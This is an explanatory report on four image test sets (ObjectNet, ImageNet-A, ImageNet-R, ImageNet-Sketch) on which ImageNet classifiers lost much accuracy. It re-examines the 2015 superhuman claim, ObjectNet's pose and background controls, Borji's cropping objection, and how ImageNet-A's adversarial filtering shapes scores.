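# ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: image test sets on which human-level ImageNet classifiers failed

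## What was claimed for ImageNet classifiers, and what is a distribution shift?

ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are four sets of test images that researchers published in 2019 and 2020. They contain the same kinds of object as ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, which are models that give an image one label from a fixed list of classes. But the objects look different. For example, a chair lies on its side in a bathroom, a dragonfly appears in a photograph that an earlier model got wrong, and a lighthouse is a cartoon. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost about 40 to 90 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, though people still recognise most of them. The size of the loss surprised many readers because researchers had been calling such classifiers superhuman since 2015.

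### The ImageNet task and the 2015 claim

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million photographs, which its makers sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. The benchmark uses a subset of these photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition, which began in 2010 and kept the same 1,000 classes from 2012. The classes include "abacus", "acoustic guitar" and 120 breeds of dog. Competitors received 1,281,167 labelled training images and 50,000 validation images for checking their progress. The organisers scored each entry on 100,000 test images whose labels they withheld.

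Every image carries exactly one label, even when it shows several things. A picture with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a model has no way of knowing which of the two the annotators had in mind. The organisers therefore let each entry make five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the first guess is correct. The error rate is whatever remains. In symbols, if image $i$ has the label $C_i$ and the model returns the guesses $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$, then

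$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j d(c_{ij}, C_i),$$

where $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. The two measures can lie far apart. One strong network of early 2015 had a top-5 error of 5.71% and a top-1 error of 21.59%.

That network comes from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the paper that made the famous claim. It reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, compared with a human error of 5.1% measured by Russakovsky and colleagues. The human figure comes from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. With 1,500 images, the first annotator's error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the network's lead of 0.16 points was well within sampling error. He and colleagues wrote that their result did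 not mean machine vision outperformed human vision on object recognition in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that are trivial for people. Technical papers and popular articles still credited neural networks with superhuman object recognition, and *OOWL500* (Leung, Ho and colleagues, 2021) cites examples of both.

### Why the benchmark could not detect a shortcut

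Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the validation and test images the same way as the training images. They queried image search engines with the name of each class, in several languages, and paid crowd workers to confirm that the object was in the image. They then split the new images at random between validation and test. This is good practice for a fair competition, but it also means that any habits of the people who take and upload photographs appear in both the training and test images.

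A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the object. In the stock example, photographs of cows tend to show green pasture, and a network may learn to answer "cow" largely because it detects the pasture. The network will do well on test photographs from the same source, since those cows stand on grass too.

The argument has an exact form. Take two decision rules, one that responds to the animal's shape and one that responds to the grass, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of images from a given source on which the two rules give different answers. Their accuracies on that source can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, then two points is the largest gap that any amount of testing on that source could establish between them. More test images reduce the sampling noise and do nothing else. To tell the rules apart one has to go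 and find cows without grass, or grass without cows. (Sheep and horses stand on grass as well, so a network that used nothing but the grass would score badly. The realistic worry is a network that needs the grass in addition to the animal.)

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example using pictures of stars and moons. Three rules correctly classify both the training and test images: going by the object's shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by the object's location. People use shape, but a standard network trained on these pictures learned to use location, and its test score did not reveal this.

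Real photographs show the same failure. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows cows on Alpine pasture that recognition software named correctly, and cows on a beach and in the waves that it missed or misnamed. These pictures are only illustrations, with no error rate attached. The paper's measurements come from twenty fixed wildlife cameras, each with its own nearly constant background, and recognition was also worse at new locations. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) gives an indoor example, in which a trained model recognizes a cow on grass but does poorly with a cow at home.

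A weakness can go unnoticed when a test set lacks a kind of image, just as it can when the images share a background. Leung and colleagues point out that people rarely upload pictures of dogs from behind, and a test set with no such pictures can't show whether a classifier fails on them. Drawings were deliberately excluded from ImageNet. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) notes that annotators were told to accept only photographs, though a few drawings slipped through. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the mistakes that GoogLeNet, the winning entry of 2014, made on the 1,500 images labelled by the first annotator. About six of roughly a hundred errors involved paintings, sketches, plush toys, statues and the like, while the annotator made no such error. Six images in 1,500 change the score by only 0.4 percentage points, so a classifier could fail on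 almost every drawing and still rank near the top.

### Distribution shift

A distribution here is the population of images that a given collection method would yield, including how common each kind of image is. In a distribution shift, the test images come from a different distribution than the training images, but the labels keep their meaning. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with turtles. Photographers usually find sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, but a tortoise in the sea is still a tortoise, so a change in how often each setting appears doesn't change the correct label for a given picture.

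Distribution shifts vary in size. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) measured one in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of features that a trained network extracts from two image collections. ImageNet's validation and test sets are about 0.99 apart by this measure, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either. The measure is rough because it depends on the network that supplies the features, but a fiftyfold difference is strong evidence of a larger shift. ImageNetV2, a test set newly collected in 2019 to resemble the original, is at the mild end of the range.

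Researchers can also create a shift artificially. ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark, uses software to add noise, blur, artificial weather or compression damage to ordinary ImageNet pictures, in 75 variants. The original labels still apply and the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but the software may produce damage unlike any found in real photographs. A natural shift is one found in real images. The four test sets here all use natural shifts, except in some ImageNet-Sketch classes, where Wang and colleagues found fewer than 50 usable sketches and added flipped and rotated copies. When these sets appeared, researchers disagreed about whether results on artificial shifts predict results on natural ones. For blur, at least, Hendrycks and colleagues found that performance on artificial blur tracked performance on 1,000 blurry photographs they collected from the web.

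From here on, this report states accuracy drops in percentage points unless it calls them relative, because the literature often uses "per cent" for both. Kaiming He and colleagues, for example, compared their 4.94% error with GoogLeNet's 6.66% and described the change both as 1.7% better and as a 26% relative improvement. The first figure is the difference in percentage points, and the second is that difference divided by GoogLeNet's error. A relative figure also depends on whether one counts errors or correct answers. The same change raises accuracy from 93.34% to 95.06%, which is a relative gain of under 2% but still a gain of 1.7 points.

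### The four test sets

The new test sets follow three designs. ObjectNet relies on controlled photography. In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, using phone software that randomly assigned the room, the object's orientation and the camera angle. Shortcuts such as recognising a cow by the pasture around it depend on the link between an object and its usual surroundings, and randomising these settings weakens that link.

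ImageNet-A was built by adversarial filtering, which means selecting images that a model gets wrong. For each class, its makers downloaded photographs, deleted those that a common classifier called ResNet-50 recognised, and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. This removes the photographs that ResNet-50 could recognise from an easy cue, along with all the others it finds easy, so a score on ImageNet-A cannot be used to estimate how often classifiers fail on photographs in general.

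The images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are mostly renditions, which depict an object in some form other than an ordinary photograph of it, such as a painting, tattoo, toy or line drawing. Renditions largely remove or change the object's natural colour and surface texture but keep its overall shape.

| Test set | Year | Authors | Images | Classes shared with ImageNet | Source of the images | What was changed |
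|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 2019 | Barbu and colleagues | 50,000 | 113 (of 313) | Crowd workers' own photographs, taken at home | Background, rotation and viewpoint, set at random |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo and similar sites | Only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | Hendrycks and colleagues | 30,000 | 200 | Mainly Flickr | Depiction: art, cartoons, toys, tattoos and others |
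| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | Wang and colleagues | 50,000 | 1,000 | Google Images | Depiction: black-and-white sketches |

The column of shared classes matters because an ImageNet classifier can only output one of its 1,000 labels. ObjectNet has 200 classes that ImageNet lacks, and tests of ImageNet classifiers leave them out. The makers of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R picked 200 classes for each set so that mistakes would be glaring. They considered mistaking a Persian cat for a candle worse than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. Their choice also removes some of the fine distinctions, such as those between breeds, on which machines had done best. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that such distinctions accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors and only 7% of GoogLeNet's. ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes, including the dog breeds.

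The four papers only partly retested the systems that beat the human figure in 2015. None of them reports a score for the ensemble behind the 4.94% error, which pooled the answers of six networks. The best single network in that ensemble, at 5.71%, would not have passed the human figure on its own. Barbu and colleagues tested six single networks: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). AlexNet was never close to human accuracy, since the version that won the 2012 competition had a top-5 error of 16.4%. ResNet-152 has a better claim to be called human-level, because it belongs to the family that won the 2015 competition with an error of 3.57%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still calls that result "super-human" and credits ResNet with being the first to pass the human figure, although the ensemble had done so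 earlier that year.

The ImageNet-R tests mostly used ResNet-50, along with some larger related networks, one of which was first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. The images in ImageNet-A were filtered using ResNet-50, then used to test networks of other designs that had played no part in the filtering. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to try out their own training method, and they tested only AlexNet and modified versions of it. Unmodified AlexNet reached a top-1 accuracy of 12.04%, but it was already seven years old, so evidence about how stronger classifiers handle sketches has to come from later tests.

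## What happened on ObjectNet's unusual poses, backgrounds and viewpoints?

ObjectNet is the only one of the four test sets whose makers decided how to position each object before anyone photographed it. Barbu and colleagues call this deliberate variation a control, after the controls in a scientific experiment.

### Collecting the photographs

The team started from a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 because workers could not easily move them, handle them safely or agree on what they were (armbands, for example), and another 52, such as golf clubs, because they were too rare. That left 313 classes.

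The photographers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker scanned a code to move the task to a phone, then chose one object out of ten or asked for ten others. The software offered uncommon objects more often than common ones, which kept the classes roughly equal in size. It described each object in a few words without a picture, because a picture of a teapot would have steered people towards similar teapots.

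Next the phone displayed a rectangular box with two labeled faces, for instance the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the object's ordinary position to one the software had chosen at random. A second animation showed the camera angle. The box then stayed on the camera screen so the worker could line up the object with it. There were four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three viewpoints (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 rotations spread over a sphere. Workers posed objects to within about 20 degrees of the requested pose.

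Workers sent in 95,824 photographs, 5,982 people in all, and the researchers kept 50,000 after checking every one by hand. Many workers who lacked the object had photographed a screen showing one, which accounted for 23% of the images. Another 20% came from workplaces where many people shared the same rooms, and about 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. The checkers were told to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so that pictures that are hard for people would stay in. According to MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*, an account from the laboratory behind the project, the design took three years and collecting the photographs took another. Many of the pictures come from outside the United States, and some show ripe oranges that are green.

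In some ways the photographs are easier than ImageNet's, because the object is usually near the middle and little hides it. But the software controlled only pose, background and viewpoint, while clutter, lighting and occlusion varied naturally in people's homes. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer also pointed out that the method adds a bias, since somebody often has to hold an object to keep it at an odd angle. Unusual rotations in ObjectNet therefore tend to appear with a hand in the picture.

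### The drop, and what fine-tuning recovered

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's images than on ImageNet's. The choice of classes does not explain the drop, because these 113 are only slightly harder than average within ImageNet. MIT CSAIL reported a fall from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%. Those are evidently top-5 figures, since ResNet-152's first guess was correct on only 29% of the ObjectNet images. Mayo's 2019 master's thesis, *Understanding object recognition performance at scale in machines and humans*, gave an earlier result from the same project, a fall from 71% to 25%.

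Newer networks did better than older ones on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores stayed about the same. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the ObjectNet team said that each point gained on ImageNet came with a one-point gain on ObjectNet.

A drop of this size could have a dull explanation. Perhaps phone pictures of household goods just look different from pictures on photo-sharing sites, and a classifier would adapt after seeing a few. The team tested this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new labelled images. (ObjectNet's licence forbids anyone to do so. The team made a one-time exception for itself, and it put a red border around every picture so that other developers can recognise the images and keep them out of training data.) They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 and measured its top-1 accuracy:

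| ObjectNet images per class used for fine-tuning | 113 shared classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 (half of the dataset) | 50% | 31% |

Barbu and colleagues took these numbers as proof that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls, not the particulars of its images. They compared the gain with an earlier survey of 11 datasets, where training on eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. That comparison seems to put ObjectNet's classifiers at a disadvantage. The survey appears to have started from a model trained on one image per class, whereas ResNet-152 had already been trained on about a thousand ImageNet pictures of each of the 113 shared classes, so it had less to gain from further training.

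The gain is also larger than MIT CSAIL implied when it wrote that the models "improved only slightly". With a modest number of examples, they went from 29% to 50%, which recovers around half of the original drop. And retraining the last layer changes only how the network weighs the features it already computes. If those features don't represent an upside-down chair well, reweighting them won't fix that, though training the whole network might. The experiment therefore can't support the stronger claim in the reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, that data alone will not fix the problem.

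### Do the three controls explain the drop?

The main evidence that background, rotation and viewpoint cause the failures is a breakdown of ResNet-152's accuracy by condition. Barbu and colleagues report that accuracy differs between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They also report that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level when only the better-performing conditions are kept. A NeurIPS reviewer called this result crucial because it seemed to rule out other causes such as lighting.

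The way they computed the gaps exaggerates them. For each class, they ranked the settings from best to worst before averaging across classes, so the first column of the average combines the best room for chairs, the best room for teapots and so on, even if those are different rooms. Chance alone would create gaps between the columns, though they reasoned that the columns would come out nearly level if the room made no difference. If you toss four identical coins 41 times each and rank them by heads, any lead the top coin has is luck. Repeating this with 113 sets of coins does not cancel the luck, because the ranking puts the luckiest coin of every set in the same column.

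How large a gap would luck produce? The estimate that follows is this report's own arithmetic. The 113 shared classes have about 164 images each, which gives $n \approx 41$ per room. If a classifier gets a share $p = 0.3$ of the images right in every room alike, its measured accuracy in one room has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{41}} \approx 0.072,$$

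or 7.2 points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of four such measurements is 2.06 standard deviations, and of three measurements 1.69.

| Condition | Settings | Images per class and setting | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 4 | about 41 | 15 | about 15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | about 55 | 15 | about 10 |

So chance could produce the whole reported effect of the room. This estimate of the chance gap is a little high, because chance moves a score less when the score is near zero, and accuracy ranged from under 5% for plates and pitchers to between 60% and 80% for plungers and drills. Correcting for that lowers the chance gap for rooms to perhaps 13 points. The squares of the true gap and the chance gap add up to roughly the square of the reported gap, so a reported gap of 15 points is consistent with a true gap of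 about 3 to 8 points. The gap for viewpoint is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the same calculation gives a true difference of about 11 points between the best and worst camera angles for a class.

The figure for rotation is harder to interpret. Each class has only about three images for each of the 50 rotations, so a class with 30% accuracy overall would often score 100% on its best rotation and 0% on its worst. The reported gap of 20 points therefore can't be the plain difference between the best and worst of all 50. The team must have grouped the rotations or measured the gap in some other way, but they don't explain which. They do warn that some rotations are missing for some classes, and that the labels record the pose they requested, which doesn't always match the pose in the image.

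The claim about restored accuracy has the same weakness, but worse. Dividing a class by room and viewpoint makes 12 groups of about 14 images, and the best of the 12 will beat the average by about 20 points through luck. Dividing it by the 50 rotations as well makes 600 possible groups for 164 images. Most of those groups are empty and nearly all the others hold one image, so choosing the groups with the best accuracy is close to choosing the images that the classifier got right.

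The strength of the evidence depends on how the team selected the images, which they describe in two ways. The paper refers to the "better-performing conditions", and selecting images on that basis would be circular. The reply to the NeurIPS reviewers mentions a subset of images "which had the same biases as those in ImageNet", on which the classifiers reached human accuracy. If the team chose that subset by looking at ImageNet, without knowing which images the classifiers would get right, the result would be strong evidence. Neither document gives the selection rule or the number of images in the subset.

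A sound analysis would be easy to run. One could rank the rooms for each class on half of its images, then measure the gap on the other half so that chance differences in the first half don't inflate it. Or one could ask people which poses and rooms are typical of each object and compare typical and untypical images. No independent analysis like this seems to have been published. The team promised additional annotations for each image along with the dataset, but the description of a public copy of ObjectNet on the model and data hosting site Hugging Face lists Barbu and colleagues' three controls without mentioning image-level labels for them.

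### Changing the pose or the background alone

Other researchers have varied one condition at a time, which avoids the ranking problem. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tests the effect of pose using 17 detailed 3D models, including a jeep, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, rendered over two typical backgrounds and a plain grey one. Abbas and Deny rotated each object around one axis at a time and compared accuracy within 10 degrees of upright with accuracy at all other angles. Only the pose differed between the two conditions, because the backgrounds were the same.

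All 38 networks tested were less accurate on the unusual poses, losing 29.5 points on average, with losses ranging from 14.5 to 45.5. Accuracy was lowest when an object was turned 90 degrees out of the plane of the picture. Even the most robust network, trained on about 300 million images, mistook a tank turned 90 degrees for a shield. Networks with very large training sets generally lost less accuracy, which suggests that more data helps.

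These results make it very plausible that rotation accounts for a large part of the drop on ObjectNet, but they don't establish how much. Each class had a single 3D model, and the researchers chose models that a ResNet-50 could recognise at least 90% of the time when upright. The effect was much smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos in which people had walked around everyday objects, and accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 for the same ten classes. They suggest that the videos may leave out the hardest poses, because somebody walking around a chair never sees it upside down. ObjectNet's workers were told to turn chairs over.

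In another experiment from the same study, the researchers rotated objects around all three axes and also changed their size. For most networks, the probability of a correct answer was close to the product of the probabilities for rotation alone and for scaling alone. By this rule, a network with 70% accuracy under each change alone would have 49% under both. This is relevant to ObjectNet, which changes several things at once, because several moderate weaknesses can combine to cause a large drop in accuracy.

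The best evidence on backgrounds comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, used software to cut out the objects, and pasted each one onto a background from another picture. In one version of the test set, the background came from a picture of the same class, so a fish was pasted onto the background of another fish picture. In the other version, it came from a picture of a random class. Both versions contain the same ragged edges and other traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

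Networks trained on the full ImageNet scored 6 to 14 points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds of the right class. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 82.3% to 76.3%. Networks trained only on the nine broad classes lost 13 to 22 points. To find out why ImageNet training helped, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of classes and the amount of data, but neither made much difference.

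Networks trained on pictures in which a strip of background covered the object still named the class correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that ImageNet backgrounds carry plenty of information about the label, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. It doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier uses that information when the object is in view. The test with swapped backgrounds is a better guide to that.

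For 87.5% of the objects, the study's researchers found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. They searched many backgrounds for this worst case, and the average background did far less harm. They also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. That estimate compares untouched photographs with pasted ones, so it includes some objects that the network missed because the cutting had damaged them. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.2% on the original pictures to 82.3% on pasted ones, even when the backgrounds still matched the class.

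A background effect of 6 to 14 points is consistent with the arithmetic above, which allows the room only a small true effect. The two measurements are not equivalent, since telling a dog from a fish is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and a kitchen and a bedroom differ less than a reef and a lawn. But both suggest that unfamiliar rooms explain a minor part of a 40-point drop. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally lost less accuracy to misleading backgrounds, even though they were also better at using backgrounds. In the same study, a network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on such images than a network with ordinary training, but was somewhat less accurate on normal pictures.

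### Borji's objection: several objects, one label

Ali Borji, a computer vision researcher, proposed a different cause in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020). Borji argued that the test had confused recognition, which means naming an object, with detection, which also requires finding it among others. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet pictures, which often show a single object from close up, while ObjectNet's photographs show rooms with other things lying about. A classifier that answers "desk" for a picture of a stapler on a desk is marked wrong, and allowing five guesses helps only if fewer than five other nameable things compete with the right answer.

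To test this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the 113 shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. In his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on whole images. For bananas it rose from about 27% to 70%. But his scores for whole images were lower than the published ones, perhaps because he had not averaged over several altered copies of each test image, a common way to raise accuracy. He could not check this because he did not have the original code. Compared with the published scores, the gain from the boxes was only about 10 points in the 2020 paper and 10 to 15 in Borji (2021), *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, a longer, peer-reviewed version.

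Borji then estimated that even in the best case, with boxes adding 30 points to the published scores, the gap to ImageNet would still be at least 15 points. In his own measurements, the gap was 25 to 35 points. He therefore agreed with the original conclusion that classifiers do much worse on ObjectNet, and disputed only how much worse. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) later used his boxes with newer networks and also reports "a solid improvement in performance".

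Borji's explanation for the gain is less certain than the gain itself. Cutting out a box removes the neighbouring objects, but it also makes the object larger, because the software enlarges the box's contents to fill the network's input. When Abbas and Deny changed only the size of an upright object, most of their networks lost a lot of accuracy, so ObjectNet's objects may be hard to recognise partly because they are small in the frame. Borji believed that ObjectNet's scenes are more cluttered than ImageNet's, but he had not counted the objects in either.

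His comparison was also uneven, because he set ObjectNet images cropped to the object's box against whole ImageNet images, and cropping can help classifiers on ImageNet too. *An Empirical Evaluation of Current Convolutional Architectures' Ability to Manage Nuisance Location* (2015) reports that top-5 error on ImageNet fell when the network received the object's box with a narrow rim around it. Cropping the ImageNet images as well would raise their score, so the true remaining gap is probably wider than his comparison implies. Some crops lower accuracy, however. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes tight crops of every labelled object in ImageNet pictures, including minor ones at the side, on which the accuracy of two strong recent models fell by more than 30 points. Widening the crops as far as possible without touching another object recovered about 10 points. Surroundings evidently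 still help a classifier when the object itself is small or unclear.

In the 2025 doctoral thesis *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul found that isolating objects made both people and machines more accurate, with machines gaining more. Boxes therefore help partly because they reduce ordinary uncertainty about which object the question refers to.

While drawing his boxes, Borji found some wrong labels, including one "pillow" and one "skirt", and many pictures that he found very hard himself, such as a printer in dim light. Some classes also overlap, so the same cloth could be called a bath towel or a dishrag. He did not report how many such cases there were. They are unlikely to explain much of the remaining gap, since seven annotators who named the objects in ObjectNet scenes for Barbu and colleagues were right about 95% of the time.

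## Why do ImageNet-A's ordinary photographs fool so many classifiers?

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues searched photographs that people had already put online and kept some on which a standard classifier failed badly. The pictures are ordinary because no software altered them, and most show familiar animals and objects. Many classifiers score about 2%, although the researchers estimate that people name about 90% of the pictures correctly.

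### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The team chose 200 classes, avoiding look-alike dog breeds, objects that had changed since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley") and overlapping classes such as "eraser", "pencil sharpener" and "pencil case". It then downloaded user-labelled photographs of animals from iNaturalist and of objects mostly from Flickr. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because the filter would have left none for some classes.

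The team filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50. One had extra training on the 200 classes alone. The other was an ordinary 1,000-class network, and the team ignored its outputs for the other 800 classes. Both networks classified ten crops of every photograph, which in the standard procedure are the four corners, the centre and the mirror image of each. The team deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class a confidence above 15%, even if it predicted another class.

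Some mistakes turned up far too often among the remaining pictures, such as mix-ups between Persian cats and lynxes. The team therefore let each combination of true class and wrong answer appear at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes went through the shortlist by hand and chose clear pictures that showed only one of them. This took several months and produced 7,500 images. (A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains objects from outside the class list.)

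For dragonflies, the numbers ran like this:

| Stage | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| After the cap of 15 per confusion | 1,452 |
| After selection by hand | 80 |

The filter removed 89% of the photographs, and about one in a thousand reached the final set. With more time, the students could have picked hundreds more. The mistakes were also varied. The shortlist had 1,452 dragonfly pictures, with at most 15 for each wrong answer, so it included at least 97 different wrong answers.

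Adversarial filtering was already common in language research, where it usually removed only the easiest examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed those of medium difficulty, keeping only the hardest.

### What other classifiers scored

Classifiers usually get 90% or more right on ordinary ImageNet pictures of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Random guessing on ImageNet-A would get 0.5% right. All the networks below were trained only on ImageNet, and none were used to select ImageNet-A's photographs.

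| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained again from scratch | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 (largest version) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 loses about 90 points of accuracy on ImageNet-A. DeiT-base is a vision transformer, a network that splits the image into patches and relates them to each other. Its design has little in common with ResNet-50's, but it still got more than two thirds of the pictures wrong.

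Hendrycks and colleagues also kept the ResNet-50 design fixed and changed its training data, mostly through data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures to make them more varied.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training (tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes) | 1.68% |
| Added pictures with textures taken from paintings | 2.30% |
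| AugMix (blends of several alterations) | 3.8% |
| Cutout (random patches hidden) | 4.4% |
| Mixup (two pictures and their labels blended) | 6.6% |
| CutMix (part of one picture pasted into another) | 7.3% |
| Scene photographs first, then ImageNet | 1.56% |
| ImageNet-21K first, then ImageNet | 11.41% |

ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet database, with about 21,000 classes. Using it gave classifiers ten times more labelled data and added about 9 points, while the best augmentation added 5. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) instead filtered the training pictures with an algorithm called AFLite. It found that training on a filtered part of ImageNet beat training on a random part of the same size by at most 2%.

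Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help either. The team fine-tuned the retrained ResNet-50 on 80% of the set, or about 30 pictures per class, and tested it on the rest. Its top-1 accuracy stayed below 2% and its top-5 accuracy below 5%, whereas on ObjectNet, 16 examples per class had added 16 points. The cap on confusions may be part of the reason, because a network that stops mistaking dragonflies for one particular other class corrects its answers on at most 15 pictures in the shortlist, and probably fewer in the final set. The experiment does show that ImageNet-A has no uniform look to which a classifier could quickly adapt.

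Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better network designs were more promising than more data, because Res2Net-50 scored 14.6%, beating the ResNet-50 trained on ten times as much data. Their numbers reasonably support this, but the better designs also had higher ordinary ImageNet accuracy, and the way the set was filtered raises the scores of such networks by an unusually large amount.

### Does the filter guarantee a low score?

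The ResNet-50 networks used to filter ImageNet-A score zero by construction, because the test set keeps only photographs they misclassified. Their low scores therefore mean nothing. Whether the same is true of another network's low score depends on how many errors that network shares with them.

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each get 90% of a pool of 10,000 photographs right. Someone collects A's 1,000 errors into a new test set. A now scores 0%. If B's errors have nothing to do with A's, B is as good on these 1,000 photographs as on any others and gets about 900 right. If B fails on exactly the same photographs as A, it gets none right. In general, if $w$ is the share of the pool that both get wrong and $a$ is A's accuracy, then

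$$\text{B's accuracy on A's errors} = 1 - \frac{w}{1-a}.$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 90% if the two networks' errors are independent ($w = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$) and zero if they are fully shared ($w = 0.1$). DenseNet-121 scored 2% on the pictures selected with ResNet-50, which is very close to the result for fully shared errors. It could not have scored so low if the two networks failed on unrelated pictures.

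Real classifiers fall between the two extremes of identical and independent errors. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, against 62% if their errors had been independent. The models' average accuracy was 75.6%. For a pair at these averages, exactly one model is right on 15% of the pictures, so each is right alone on about 7.5%. Since each model gets 24.4% of the pictures wrong, a typical second model would get about 31% (7.5/24.4) of the first one's errors right on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

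DenseNet-121 probably scored 2% rather than 31% in large part because the filter was so strict. It required two networks to fail on ten crops of each picture, with little confidence in the right answer, which removed borderline pictures that another network might well get right. The hand selection also removed pictures with several valid labels, where luck often decides which model counts as correct. A looser filter would therefore have produced a smaller drop. But no filter of this kind could bring the accuracy of unrelated networks close to zero unless they shared many confident mistakes.

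Examples that fool one model don't always fool another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in language research, questions that defeated the model BERT did not reliably defeat the weaker GPT-1. For image networks, however, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that different families make very similar errors, and suggests that they use fairly similar strategies. Networks can also share errors because some images are hard for any observer, such as those where the animal is tiny or half-hidden. But estimated human accuracy is 90%, so this can explain only some of the errors.

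The low scores of DenseNet-121, which is about as good as ResNet-50, and ResNet-152, which is better, are much stronger evidence of a common weakness than AlexNet's 1.8%. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that a weaker ImageNet model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong, and that this becomes rarer as the gap in accuracy widens. AlexNet's score is therefore roughly what one would expect from a weak network on a strong network's errors.

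### Who the filter treats unfairly

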